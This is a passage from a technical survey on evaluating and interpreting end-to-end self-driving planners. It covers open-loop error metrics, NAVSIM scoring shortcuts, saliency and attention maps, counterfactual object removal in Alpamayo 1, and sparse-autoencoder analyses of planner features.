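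The suggested fix is to withhold the base action from the added network, but this too depends on the network being small. The theorem allows the network to be any function of its inputs. The base policy computes its action from the images, the robot's state and an instruction, and the added network also sees the images and the state. If the instruction is fixed and the base policy always responds the same way to the same input, a powerful enough network could still recompute the base action and cancel it.

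The experimental support is suggestive but thin. In a simulated task of sticking a pad onto a target, the base policy succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the correction network raised this to 95% when the network did not receive the base policy's action, and lowered it to 40% when it did. Even with the base action, however, the correction network raised average coverage of the target from 39% to 51%. Each figure is an average over only ten trials.

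Guo and colleagues say that the central assumption fails for ordinary driving policies. The training target is the human's action, which does not contain the car's speed or previous action as a term. In the traffic-light example, a policy that copies the previous action is wrong once in 400 decisions, while one that uses the light can be right every time. Collecting more drives of the same kind doesn't change that ratio, so the pressure to learn about the light stays weak, though it never disappears. Recordings with more starts and stops would strengthen that pressure, as would giving extra weight to the moments when the driver's action changes.

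The theorem could apply to a car with a separate correction module that receives the planner's path and learns how a safety driver's path differs from it. An auditor could spot this design from a list of the module's inputs and training targets, without a test drive.

### Displacement error and planners without cameras

The usual open-loop score is the average displacement error (ADE), which many driving papers call the L2 error. It is the average distance between the predicted position p̂ and the recorded position p over T future moments:

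ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

Research groups average errors differently. In the red-light example, some would average the errors of 0, 1 and 2 metres at the one-, two- and three-second marks, which gives 1 metre. Others would first average all the errors up to each mark, which gives 0, 0.5 and 1 metres, and then average those to get 0.5 metres. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports that the published code of well-known planners followed different protocols, so figures from separate papers may not be comparable.

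In 2023, most such comparisons used nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. That year, *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, by Zhai, Feng and colleagues at Baidu, tested a planner that used no camera or lidar. The planner was a three-layer network that took 21 numbers as input: the car's recent positions, velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a leading planner that used cameras.

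The command revealed part of the answer because it was based on where the human went over the next three seconds. Without the command, the error was still only 0.35 metres. VAD had fewer collisions (0.14% against 0.19%), but the difference was only two or three cases out of 4,819. The collision test was also crude. It placed objects on a half-metre grid and counted about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions.

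Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) followed up in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*. They removed the past positions, which came from the human driver and could leak the answer, and scored all the planners with the same code. They also added a measure of how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road. The table gives some of their results, including those for UniAD, another leading camera-based planner.

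| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | Average error (m) | Collisions (%) | Crosses road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Small network | No | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD, blank images | Blank | Yes | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |

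With blank images, VAD detected no objects, but the average error in its predicted path rose by only 9 centimetres. With intact images, halving the speed reading raised the average error to 3.19 metres, and setting it to an unrealistic 100 metres per second raised it to 208 metres.

These results show that VAD's error score hardly depended on its cameras. The car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, and in those cases it's a good guess that the car will carry on as before for the next three seconds. Blank images still raised VAD's collision rate by more than half, so the results don't show that it ignored its cameras.

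Each added measure can also miss bad driving. UniAD has an optional step that adjusts its path to avoid other road users. This step cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. Counting road-edge crossings is not enough either, because a car that stays put rarely crosses the edge.

*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) warns that a low open-loop error reveals little about whether a planner reasons over the scene. This is partly because a planner can often score well on the test scenes by continuing its current motion. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested a camera-free network on more varied traffic and found that it had both the largest open-loop error and the worst closed-loop driving of the planners compared. Open-loop error can therefore be informative in scenes where continuing the current motion is usually wrong.

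### What the PDM score repairs

The NAVSIM benchmark replaced distance from the human's path with a judgement of the path itself. Its Predictive Driver Model score (PDM score, or PDMS) grades each four-second simulation:

PDMS = NC · DAC · (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids causing a collision, and DAC measures whether it stays on drivable ground. These two terms multiply the rest of the score, so a crash can reduce the whole score to zero. TTC rewards keeping enough time before a potential collision, EP rewards progress, and C rewards comfort. The recorded human drivers score 94.8 out of 100 and lose points almost entirely on progress.

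Under NAVSIM's scoring, the policy in the red-light example would lose little or nothing if it stopped safely, but its whole score if it hit the car in front. ADE misses this difference. NAVSIM also leaves out scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed and direction. As a result, a planner that always keeps the same speed and direction scores 20.7 and a small network given only ego status scores 66.4, both well below the 93.7 of the scoring planner DrivoR.

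The extended version (EPDMS) adds two more multipliers, for obeying traffic lights and driving in the correct direction, so running a red light can now reduce the score to zero. It also adds lane keeping and two more comfort measures to the weighted average. The second version of NAVSIM, which uses this score, also tests the planner from positions it might have reached a few seconds later, using synthetic images, and lets the surrounding traffic react. This partly tests whether a policy can recover from its own errors.

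Löwens and colleagues, a team at Bosch and the University of Lübeck, then asked how much of a high score requires seeing the current traffic. They replaced DrivoR's camera images with information stored from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot, then retrained the planner. This information could show the road layout and whether a place tends to be busy, but not the current cars, pedestrians or traffic-light colours. The retrained planner still received its ego status.

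| DrivoR's input | PDMS | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Ego status and cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 |
| Ego status and memories | 91.1 | 45.0 |
| Ego status only | 72.9 | 28.3 |

The planner with memories avoided causing a collision in 98.3% of cases, compared with 99.0% with cameras. In most of the scenes examined where it stopped for a red light or a crosswalk it could not see, the ego status showed that the human had already begun to brake, and the memory of the crosswalk was a cue to keep braking. The planner also drove more slowly in places that are often crowded, and driving slowly avoids most problems over four seconds.

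The experiment exposes a weakness in the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the ordinary DrivoR ignores traffic. DrivoR's NAVSIM score can't establish whether it responds to other cars, but results on Bench2Drive suggest that it does to some extent. Bench2Drive routes are longer and start from a standstill. The camera version successfully completed 30.5% of them, compared with 9.5% for the memory version.

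*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) reports NAVSIM scores of 87.9 and 87.5 for two planners that received exact descriptions of the scene instead of images. Both scored lower than the planner that could not see the scene. Part of the reason may be that DrivoR trains directly on the components of the score. Still, if perfect knowledge of the traffic raises the score so little, the score can't be a good measure of how well a planner understands traffic.

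The best planners now score within about a point of the human drivers, so better reactions have little room to raise the score. *S2Planner* (2026), which reports its own NAVSIM results, cautions that the score does not establish how a planner performs in interactive traffic. For example, *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) examined the closed-loop failures of a camera-based imitation planner and found that it did not respond enough to the vehicles around it.

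### Steering towards the target point

Shortcuts can also raise closed-loop scores. Around 2023, the best planners in CARLA covered routes of about 1.5 kilometres without drifting off course, although their training included no special examples of recovery. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) traced this ability to stay on course to the route input, a series of target points in the centre of the lane, on average 30 metres apart. The expert always drove through these points, so the networks learned to steer towards the nearest one.

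To test this, the researchers trained two versions of one planner, TransFuser. The version with target points completed 84% of the route on average and never strayed far from it. The version with only commands such as "turn right" completed 56%. When the researchers forced the car out of its lane, the planned path bent towards the next target point. Each point thus corrected the steering errors that had built up since the last one.

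The habit fails when the next point lies beyond a bend. The planner steers straight toward it and cuts across the oncoming lane. In one such case, TransFuser's own map of the road was quite accurate, but the planned path didn't follow it. An engineer who checked only the map would have concluded that the network had taken the bend into account.

Jaeger and colleagues found that TransFuser averaged its image features over the whole scene before planning, which discarded much of the information about where things were. When they replaced this step with one that keeps the positions, route completion rose to 93% and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from shifted and rotated cameras reduced those collisions to 0.10 per kilometre.

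The same paper explains why TransFuser seemed cautious, slowing down at green lights and near cyclists who might cut in. The expert program it imitated used only four target speeds, but TransFuser averaged the plausible ones. When the researchers made a version that picked the most likely speed instead, collisions with vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. The averaging did make the car safer, but changing the output format was enough to remove the benefit.

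The target-point shortcut depends on how a planner receives its route. On NAVSIM, DrivoR gets only a coarse command, so it has no target point to follow. For a system that receives route points, an auditor with black-box access can move a point a few metres sideways and leave the camera images unchanged. If the planned path leaves the lane to follow the point, the planner is relying more on the route than on the road shown in the images.

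## Which parts of the scene does a decision depend on?

Moving a route point to see how the planned path changes is a counterfactual edit, in which someone changes one thing in a policy's input and records the effect on its output. Camera images are harder to edit than route points, so many researchers have instead tried to use the network's internal values to find which parts of an image matter. They draw saliency maps, which mark the parts that most affected the output, by some measure.

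### How to compute a saliency map

One common measure is the gradient. If S is the steering output and x is the brightness of a pixel, a gradient map shows ∂S/∂x for each pixel, or how much the steering would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient describes only tiny changes, so it can be close to zero at a red light even if painting out the whole light would change the plan.

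*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) uses a different measure for PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network. PilotNet's early layers produce grids of activations that respond to patterns at each place in the image, and the grids get coarser from layer to layer. The method averages the grids within each layer, enlarges the top layer's average to the size of the one below, and multiplies the two point by point, so a place keeps a high value only if both layers are active there. It repeats this down to the original image.

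In the published examples, the maps highlight lane markings and the lower edges of cars but not a crosswalk line running across the road. On roads without markings, they highlight parked cars or the grass at the edge. One map highlights a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the team believed the training data contained none.

The method used to make these maps leaves out PilotNet's last layers, which convert the features into a steering value. Two networks with the same early layers would therefore get identical maps even if one steered left where the other steered right. To address this, the team tested the maps on 200 images. They widened the highlighted regions by 30 pixels and shifted them sideways, leaving the rest of the image in place. This changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

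The shift test is good evidence that PilotNet steers by something in the highlighted regions. It doesn't show which object matters, because all the highlighted objects moved together. A parked car could be bright on the map but have no effect on the steering, which could depend entirely on the lane line beside it.

### Attention maps

Some networks use attention, a mechanism that weights each part of the input to control how much of it reaches the later layers. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, added attention to a steering network, dividing a total weight of 1 among 200 image locations. The network steered about as accurately with attention as without it. For example, on one dataset, the average steering error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.54 degrees without it.

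Kim and Canny expected attention to give high weight to some areas that don't influence steering, such as trees and bushes where road signs often stand, which later layers would then reject. They grouped the high-weight areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. On two datasets, 62% and 58% of the blobs made no real difference, so they removed those blobs from the map. This gives better evidence that the remaining blobs influence steering, but the training images contained no black patches, so part of the effect may come from the patch itself.

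In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) avoided black patches by using PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of objects instead of images. They could delete a car from the list without changing anything else. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they compared the effect of deleting each object with the attention the planner had given it.

Listing the same objects in a different order should not affect the plan, but it could change the planned speed by 2 metres per second or the path by 1.5 metres (the 99th percentile of such changes). An object therefore counted as relevant only if deleting it had a larger effect than that. On straight roads with one lane in each direction, attention identified the relevant object 98.3% of the time. This fell to about 85% at junctions with one relevant object, and where two objects mattered, attention identified only about half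 of them. In one example, the highest attention went to a car leaving the junction, and the method missed a car crossing the planner's path.

False alarms were common too. Even at the strictest setting, when attention singled out one object on a single-lane straight road, deleting that object had a relevant effect only 27.9% of the time. The high threshold partly explains this, since a car that slowed the planner by 1.5 metres per second would count as irrelevant. But attention also tended to fall on the car directly ahead whether or not it affected the plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest this comes from the program PlanT learned to imitate, which sets its speed according to the car ahead.

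### Maps that survive random weights

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the trained weights are replaced with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers, randomizing the layers from the output down and recomputing the maps. Plain gradient maps changed, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map however many layers were randomized.

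Two other methods were harder to judge by eye. Their pictures still showed the outline of a bird after the team had randomised many layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. The team also found that an edge detector, which involves no training, produced pictures much like those of the methods that failed. A map of a street could therefore outline cars and lane markings simply because they have sharp edges.

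*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of these sanity checks depends on the task and the images, which casts doubt on how much they prove about any one method. Guided backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one of them determined the right answer. Street scenes are closer to this case than to a picture of a single bird. But passing means only that the map depends on the model's weights. The map could still mark the wrong objects, and nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

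Saliency maps remain useful because they take little computation. PilotNet's test car showed them live on a monitor, whereas testing every object in a scene takes a separate run for each one. If a map highlights a billboard, an engineer can then test whether the billboard affects the driving. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) applied the idea in training by rewarding a driving network for responding to small, distinct regions of the image. The network committed fewer infractions in the CARLA simulator. The added reward may have improved the driving by reducing redundancy between features, so the result doesn't show that the maps explain the decisions.

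### Painting objects out of camera images

The most thorough object-removal study of a camera-based policy is *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026), which applies Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis (CVAA) to Alpamayo 1. Alpamayo 1 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and text and outputs both language and a driving trajectory. NVIDIA, which previously called the model Alpamayo-R1, offers it for non-commercial use (*Alpamayo R1 10B*, 2025).

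The team chose the front-camera image with the most detected objects from each of 210 nuScenes scenes. One program found the objects and another traced their outlines. An image generator then removed each object in turn and filled the gap with plausible background, a technique called inpainting. This gave 3,062 pairs of original and edited images.

Alpamayo 1 produces its trajectories by random sampling, so the same image can lead to different paths. Panda and colleagues averaged K sampled paths into a mean path p̄ for each image, then measured the average deviation (AD) between the two means over T future positions:

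AD = (1/T) · Σ ‖p̄ₜ(edited) − p̄ₜ(original)‖

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) gives T as 64, at ten positions per second. As a shorter example, suppose a policy plans to be 11, 20 and 27 metres ahead after one, two and three seconds because of a red light. With the light painted out, it plans to continue at 12 metres per second and reach 12, 24 and 36 metres. The differences are 1, 4 and 9 metres, so the AD is about 4.7 metres. The formula doesn't use the human's path, because AD measures influence, not accuracy.

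Removing a red light shifted Alpamayo's path by 0.758 metres on average, and removing a green one shifted it by 0.229 metres. A larger shift for red lights is desirable, since a car that is free to go should drive much the same without the light. But the team could determine the colour of only 119 of the 531 traffic lights, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the size of the lights or the speed of the car.

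Averages for whole classes show a less clear pattern. Buses had the largest, at 0.663 metres, and fire hydrants came second at 0.540, though there were only 17 of them. Traffic lights (0.482) came ahead of people (0.458) and cars (0.348).

Individual scenes gave stranger results. In one, the most influential object was something that the detection program had labelled a tennis racket. In others, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road ranked above one stepping into the car's path, and a traffic light whose signal was not visible ranked above the car immediately ahead.

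### How much of the shift comes from the object?

Panda and colleagues ran everything three times with different random seeds, the numbers that start the sampling. Only 5.7% of objects kept their exact rank within the scene across runs. Of the objects ranked in the top three, 39.7% stayed there.

These figures are low but well above chance. The scenes contain about 15 objects on average. If ranks were random, an object in such a scene would keep its rank in all three runs about 0.4% of the time, and an object in the top three would stay there about 4% of the time. Exact rank is also a strict measure, because a quarter of the cars shifted the path by less than 6 centimetres, and the order of objects with such small effects means little. The rankings therefore contain some information about the most influential objects but very little about the rest.

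Some of the instability probably comes from how the team ran the model. Alpamayo 1 normally receives four frames from each of four cameras. In CVAA, the team gave it a single still from the front camera and set the other camera inputs to zero. The model can judge a pedestrian's direction from a still only by posture, which may explain why someone who had finished crossing could rank above someone about to start.

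The nuScenes images are a further difficulty. In *BADAS-3.0*, Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini (2026) ran the Alpamayo models on them with all four cameras. The first path sampled from Alpamayo-R1 was off by 4.78 metres on average, worse than the 3.71 metres from assuming the car keeps its speed and direction. For the later Alpamayo 1.5, changing the random seed moved this average error by up to a metre on nuScenes, but by only about 5 centimetres on cameras like those it was trained with. Averaging six paths, which is closer to what CVAA does, reduced the nuScenes variation to about 0.36 metres. So a model that gives unstable rankings on unfamiliar cameras might give much steadier ones on the kind it was trained with.

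Higher-ranked objects also tend to be larger, which makes the ranking harder to interpret. The top-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average, the second-ranked 13,932, and those below fifth place fewer than 5,000. Large objects are often close to the car and in its way, so they should matter more. But removing a bus also makes the image generator redraw a large part of the picture, and any flaw in the new background could shift the path. Repainting an equally large patch of wall or empty road would help separate the two effects, but CVAA has no such control.

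Inpainting also doesn't always work. In *TrafficImag* (2026), a test of image editors on roadside scenes, the best editor removed the vehicle in 90% of cases. CVAA used a different editor and a different camera view.

Panda and colleagues also report that 49.3% of the removals brought the model's best path closer to the human's. They take this as a sign that the model responds to the whole scene rather than tracking the most safety-critical object. The figure is weak evidence for that, because about half of the removals would bring the path closer even if they only added noise.

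Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) fixed several of these problems in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They used recordings in Alpamayo's own format, removed each object from every frame of every camera that showed it, and ran the original and edited versions with the same seed. Five people rated samples from three removal methods, and the team chose the highest-rated method, which scored 4.61 out of 5. They then discarded edits that left traces, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights.

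The team also blanked all the cameras to see how far the path could move. For Alpamayo-R1 it moved 3.24 metres on average, which gives a scale for judging a shift of half a metre. But they removed only objects named in the model's written reasons, so their study can't detect reliance on anything left out of those reasons, such as a tennis racket.

### Removing road users who should not matter

CVAA has no independent record of which objects should matter. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) created one for Waymo's public motion data in *Causal Agents*. Five people watched each scene and marked every road user that might influence the driver of the recording car. The team counted a road user as relevant if even one person marked it, yet only 13% of road users met this standard.

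The team then deleted all the other road users and ran several prediction models to predict where the recording car would go. These models take positions and a map as input instead of images, so deletion leaves no visual flaws. Each model predicts six possible paths, and its error (minADE) is the average distance between the human's path and the closest of the six. Since the deleted road users had no influence on the driver, a good model should make the same predictions without them. Instead, the error in a typical scene changed by 0.07 to 0.23 metres, which is 25% to 38% of the original error. Most scenes changed little, but in some the error changed by more than a metre.

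The error fell in 43.0% of scenes, so gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average. For one model, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, while the typical change in a single scene, up or down, was 0.141 metres. A benchmark that reports only averages would not show most of this sensitivity.

Deleting relevant road users changed the models' error by 0.145 metres on average, while deleting the same number of irrelevant ones changed it by 0.051 metres. Removing all the irrelevant road users has a large effect partly because there are many of them, and nearly empty scenes may have been rare in training. Roelofs and colleagues also found examples where the predicted path broke the road rules once the other vehicles were gone, which suggests that a model had used those vehicles instead of the map to locate the road.

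Relying on parked cars would be a weakness in a driving policy, because a car park is sometimes empty. Randomly leaving out stationary road users during training reduced one model's sensitivity from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and also lowered its ordinary error.

### What an auditor can conclude from unstable attributions

An auditor can't use rankings like CVAA's to identify which object made the car brake in a particular scene. Averages over many scenes are more reliable. Alpamayo's stronger response to red lights than to green ones is a reasonable provisional finding, and an auditor could strengthen it by comparing lights of similar size at similar speeds.

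An auditor studying a single scene first needs to know how much the path varies when the scene is unchanged. In the earlier example of a car braking for a red light behind another car, they could run the original scene with 20 seeds and record the spread of paths. They could then rerun the same seeds after removing the light, the car ahead, or both, and after repainting a patch of building as a control.

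Removing both cues together matters because either one may be enough to produce the same decision. In an example from Roelofs and colleagues, two pedestrians block the road and removing only one doesn't change the path, so a test that removes one object at a time would score both as irrelevant. In the red-light scene, if the path changes only when the light and the car ahead are both gone, either cue is enough to make the policy brake. If the policy still brakes with both gone, the auditor should suspect the stop line or the car's ego status. Testing every pair in a scene with 15 objects takes 105 edits, so the auditor has to choose the groups that matter for safety.

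Instability can also reveal a problem with the policy itself. Suppose that a policy using its normal cameras plans paths that vary more between seeds than between scenes with and without a pedestrian in the road. The auditor may not be able to say what the policy relies on, but has good reason to doubt that it reliably responds to the pedestrian. The auditor can run this test without access to the weights, as long as the manufacturer lets them supply edited recordings and fix the seed.

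## Can the features inside the network be read and changed?

An auditor with white-box access can record the network's activations between the camera and the planned path, look for values that rise when a red light appears, then change those values and see whether the car still plans to stop. In a modern planner, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers first have to rewrite the activations in a more readable form.

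### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has units because each feature has its own direction in the space of activations instead of its own unit. Suppose a layer has two units and three features. A red light adds (1, 0) to the activations, a car ahead adds (−0.5, 0.87) and a stop line adds (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit responds to all three, so nobody can tell from its value alone what is in the scene. If only one of the three is present, the two values together identify it. This fails when too many features are active at once. If all three are present at equal strength, their contributions cancel out to (0, 0). Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, so more features can be active at once before they interfere with each other.

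A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that tries to recover these directions from recorded activations. Its encoder multiplies the list of activations x by a matrix W to get one number per feature. The common "top-k" version keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero, along with any negative ones:

z = ReLU(TopK(Wx, k))

The decoder then adds up the directions d of the active features, each multiplied by its strength in z:

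x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m·d_m

Training adjusts W and the directions to make the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖² small. For the activations (−0.5, 0.87), a perfect SAE would set the car-ahead feature to 1 and the other two to 0. Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always returning the average activation.

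This loss doesn't refer to roads or traffic, so the features are numbered directions without names. To label a feature, researchers look for what the scenes where it is most active have in common. They can then steer it, which means raising or lowering its strength, decoding the result and running the rest of the network on the changed activations. Setting the strength to zero removes the feature. If the planned path changes, the feature affects driving, but its label may still be wrong.

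### Four clusters in a single-camera planner

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a planner they built and trained on 250,000 samples of Waymo's public driving data. The planner uses one front camera. It first computes a list of 384 numbers from the car's last four seconds of motion and a route command (left, right or straight). Four processing blocks then add information from the image to this list. Finally, the planner turns the list into 50 candidate paths and picks the one with the lowest predicted error.

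The team trained an SAE on the list after the last block. The SAE has 384 features, of which at most 24 are active at a time. 384 features is unusually few for a layer with 384 units. SAEs for language models often have 32 times as many features as the layer has units, to undo superposition, but this one can't separate more features than there are units. The paper gives no figure for how well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

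The team linked features that tended to be active in the same scenes, which produced four clusters containing 161 features. One cluster was most active in scenes of slow driving straight ahead, one in fast driving straight ahead, one in slow left turns and one in slow right turns. When the team assigned every scene to its most active cluster, the cluster matched the route command 98.3% of the time.

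This figure is less impressive than it looks, because the route command is one of the planner's inputs and could be read from there with perfect accuracy. The car's speed, which separates the two straight-ahead clusters, can also be computed from the inputs. Most of the scenes are also straight-ahead driving. The accuracy was 99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right, which implies that always answering "straight" would have been correct in roughly 78% to 89% of cases. The clusters show that the SAE kept these inputs in an orderly form, which is a reasonable first check, but they don't show what the planner takes from the camera.

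In a separate test, Gagvani and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the features came from each input. They ran each of 9,000 images with all three route commands and two motion histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variance, and combinations of the image with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds came from the route command, the motion history and the combination of the two.

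The camera affects the features, but less than the other inputs do. The exact shares depend on the test, which paired images with commands that may not have suited the road, such as a left turn where the road has no left turn. An input can also be important even if its share of the variance is small. For example, a feature that is active only at red lights adds little to the total variance, because most scenes have no red light.

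### From a red light to the brakes

In the next experiment, which was closer to what an auditor needs, the team used an image editor to change camera images and left the motion history and route command alone. The edits, made to 615 of 1,000 scenes, included 193 lights changed from green to red, 145 added pedestrians and 46 added stop signs. In one example, a red light strongly changed a few features, and the planned path went from driving on to a full stop. In another, a clearly visible new stop sign barely shortened the path. The editor also made mistakes, such as deleting parked cars while adding a sign. The paper shows selected scenes and doesn't report how often each kind of edit changed the plan.

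Steering some features gave clear results. When the team amplified feature 137, braking rose by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, and it rose in all 64 scenes where the feature was naturally most active. But feature 137 belongs to the cluster for fast driving straight ahead, so an auditor who relied on that label would not expect it to slow the car down. The features that most reliably control sideways movement and curvature don't belong to any cluster.

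If the features explained why the car stops, those that respond when a red light is edited into the scene should also cause braking when amplified. The team compared each feature's response to such edits with its effect on braking, using the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians. The directions agreed in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. The planner may use many features together to brake, in which case testing them one at a time would understate the connection. Either way, an auditor can't assume that a feature that responds to red lights makes the car stop.

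How a feature normally varies with the plan is not a reliable guide to what amplifying it will do either. The team compared the two across features. For sideways movement they were fairly well correlated (0.69), but for curvature the correlation was −0.29, which the paper attributes partly to curvature being numerically sensitive.

Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to correct the planner's ranking of candidate paths, which reduced the average error by 3.44%, compared with 2.74% for a correction based on the raw activations. With a base error of 1.40 metres, the difference is about a centimetre. The whole study is open-loop, so nobody knows whether steering a feature would have the same effect in closed-loop driving.

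### How a car ahead affects the traffic-light score

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) adds SAEs to two existing planners that rank candidate paths, GTRS and iPad. GTRS, from *Generalized Trajectory Scoring*, has a separate output, called a head, for each part of the NAVSIM score, such as avoiding collisions or obeying traffic lights. iPad repeatedly refines a set of proposed paths and predicts one overall score for each. The SAE sits just before the scoring step and runs once for every candidate path, so a feature can raise the score of one path and lower that of another in the same scene. In one scene, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was highly active but lowered the score of the path that went straight on.

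To find out which features affect which head, the researchers used two methods. Attribution patching multiplies the slope of a head's output with respect to a feature by the feature's distance from its average:

influence ≈ (∂f/∂z) · (z − z̄)

Suppose a feature has a strength of 3 in some scene and 1 on average, and the traffic-light score rises by 0.05 for each unit of strength. Attribution patching estimates the feature's influence as 0.05 × (3 − 1) = 0.10. It is quick because one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features at once. Activation patching is slower but exact. It sets the feature to its average of 1, runs the scoring step again and records the change. If the score drops from 0.99 to 0.95, the real influence is 0.04. Motzkus and Bernhard used attribution patching to draw up a shortlist and activation patching to check it. A feature with a slope close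 to zero could miss the shortlist even if removing it would have a large effect.

Motzkus and Bernhard applied this to a group of GTRS features that are active when there is a car ahead. These features influenced every head. They influenced the collision heads much more for paths that would hit the car ahead than for safe paths, as one would hope. But one of them, feature 58, also notably influenced the traffic-light head. Motzkus and Bernhard conclude that the planner has learned that a car close ahead often means a junction or a light, so it uses the car as a cue for the light.

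This would be an important finding for the red-light example, where the auditor wants to know whether the car would still stop if the car ahead ran the light. Activation patching is good evidence that feature 58 affects the traffic-light score inside this planner. The evidence for the feature's label is weaker, because the researchers named it after the scenes where it is most active, and many scenes with a car close ahead are queues at lights. Feature 58 might therefore represent a queue at a junction, or even the light itself. Painting out only the car, and then only the light, would help to distinguish these possibilities, but the paper reports no such test. It also doesn't show a case in which the feature made the planner choose a path through a red light. GTRS scored 0.999 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights, so the benchmark contains almost no failures to explain.

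The result for iPad is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on labels. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera's image, none of the features changed, and they found no measurable gradient from the planner's output back to that camera. The planner had apparently learned not to use the camera, perhaps because the training data never required it. An auditor would want to know this, since a manufacturer might list a rear camera as a safety feature. An auditor with only black-box access could come to suspect it by blanking the rear camera in many scenes and checking whether the path ever moves. The internal test is more convincing because it shows that the image doesn't even reach the features.

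### Removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to repair GTRS. Feature 177 negatively influenced several heads, and features 59 and 71 correlated closely with it. Setting all three to zero raised the extended NAVSIM score (EPDMS, here on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.496 to 0.593. The planner without an SAE scored 0.524.

The planner also became more cautious. Its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538, while its scores rose from 0.746 to 0.875 for staying on drivable ground and from 0.918 to 0.972 for avoiding collisions. Part of the gain may come from slower driving in general, and the paper doesn't compare the removal with a simpler way of slowing the planner.

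Putting an SAE into the planner changes the score even if nobody removes a feature, because the planner then runs on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations. Small errors in x̂ can change which candidate path the planner ranks highest.

| SAE inserted in GTRS | Explained variance | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.524 |
| 128 features, 32 active | 0.981 | 0.418 |
| 256 features, 64 active | 0.995 | 0.496 |
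| 1,024 features, 128 active | 0.992 | 0.552 |
| 256 features, three removed | – | 0.593 |

Explained variance is a poor guide to whether the planner with an SAE inserted still drives like the planner under audit. An SAE that lost less than 2% of the variance lowered the score by a fifth. The largest SAE raised the score above the original planner's before anyone had labelled or removed any of its features. Removing the three features therefore gains only 0.041 over the planner with the unedited SAE, compared with 0.097 over the original planner.

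The gain may also be due to chance. The paper reports scores on NAVSIM's evaluation data but doesn't state that the researchers used different scenes to select the three features. There are about 2.8 million ways to choose three features out of 256, so a search guided by the test scores would probably find some that help by chance. Motzkus and Bernhard describe a more limited search, based on influence on the heads, which makes this less of a concern. Selecting the features on one set of drives and scoring the result on another would settle whether the gain is real. Removing several random sets of three features would also show how unusual it is.

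The paper doesn't identify what features 177, 59 and 71 represent. Even if the improvement is real, an engineer who removes them doesn't know what the planner has stopped responding to. It could be a harmful shortcut, or a cue that matters in situations the benchmark doesn't contain.

### Preventing simulated crashes in driving world models

A driving world model learns to predict both how a scene will develop and what the car should do. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, studied three of these models, at three layers each. An ordinary SAE feature is a single direction and can only vary in strength. The team also used blocks of four directions, so one block could represent, for example, different kinds of cars or cars seen from different angles. Their own version also lets a block contribute to neighbouring parts of the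 image, because things like roads extend across many of them.

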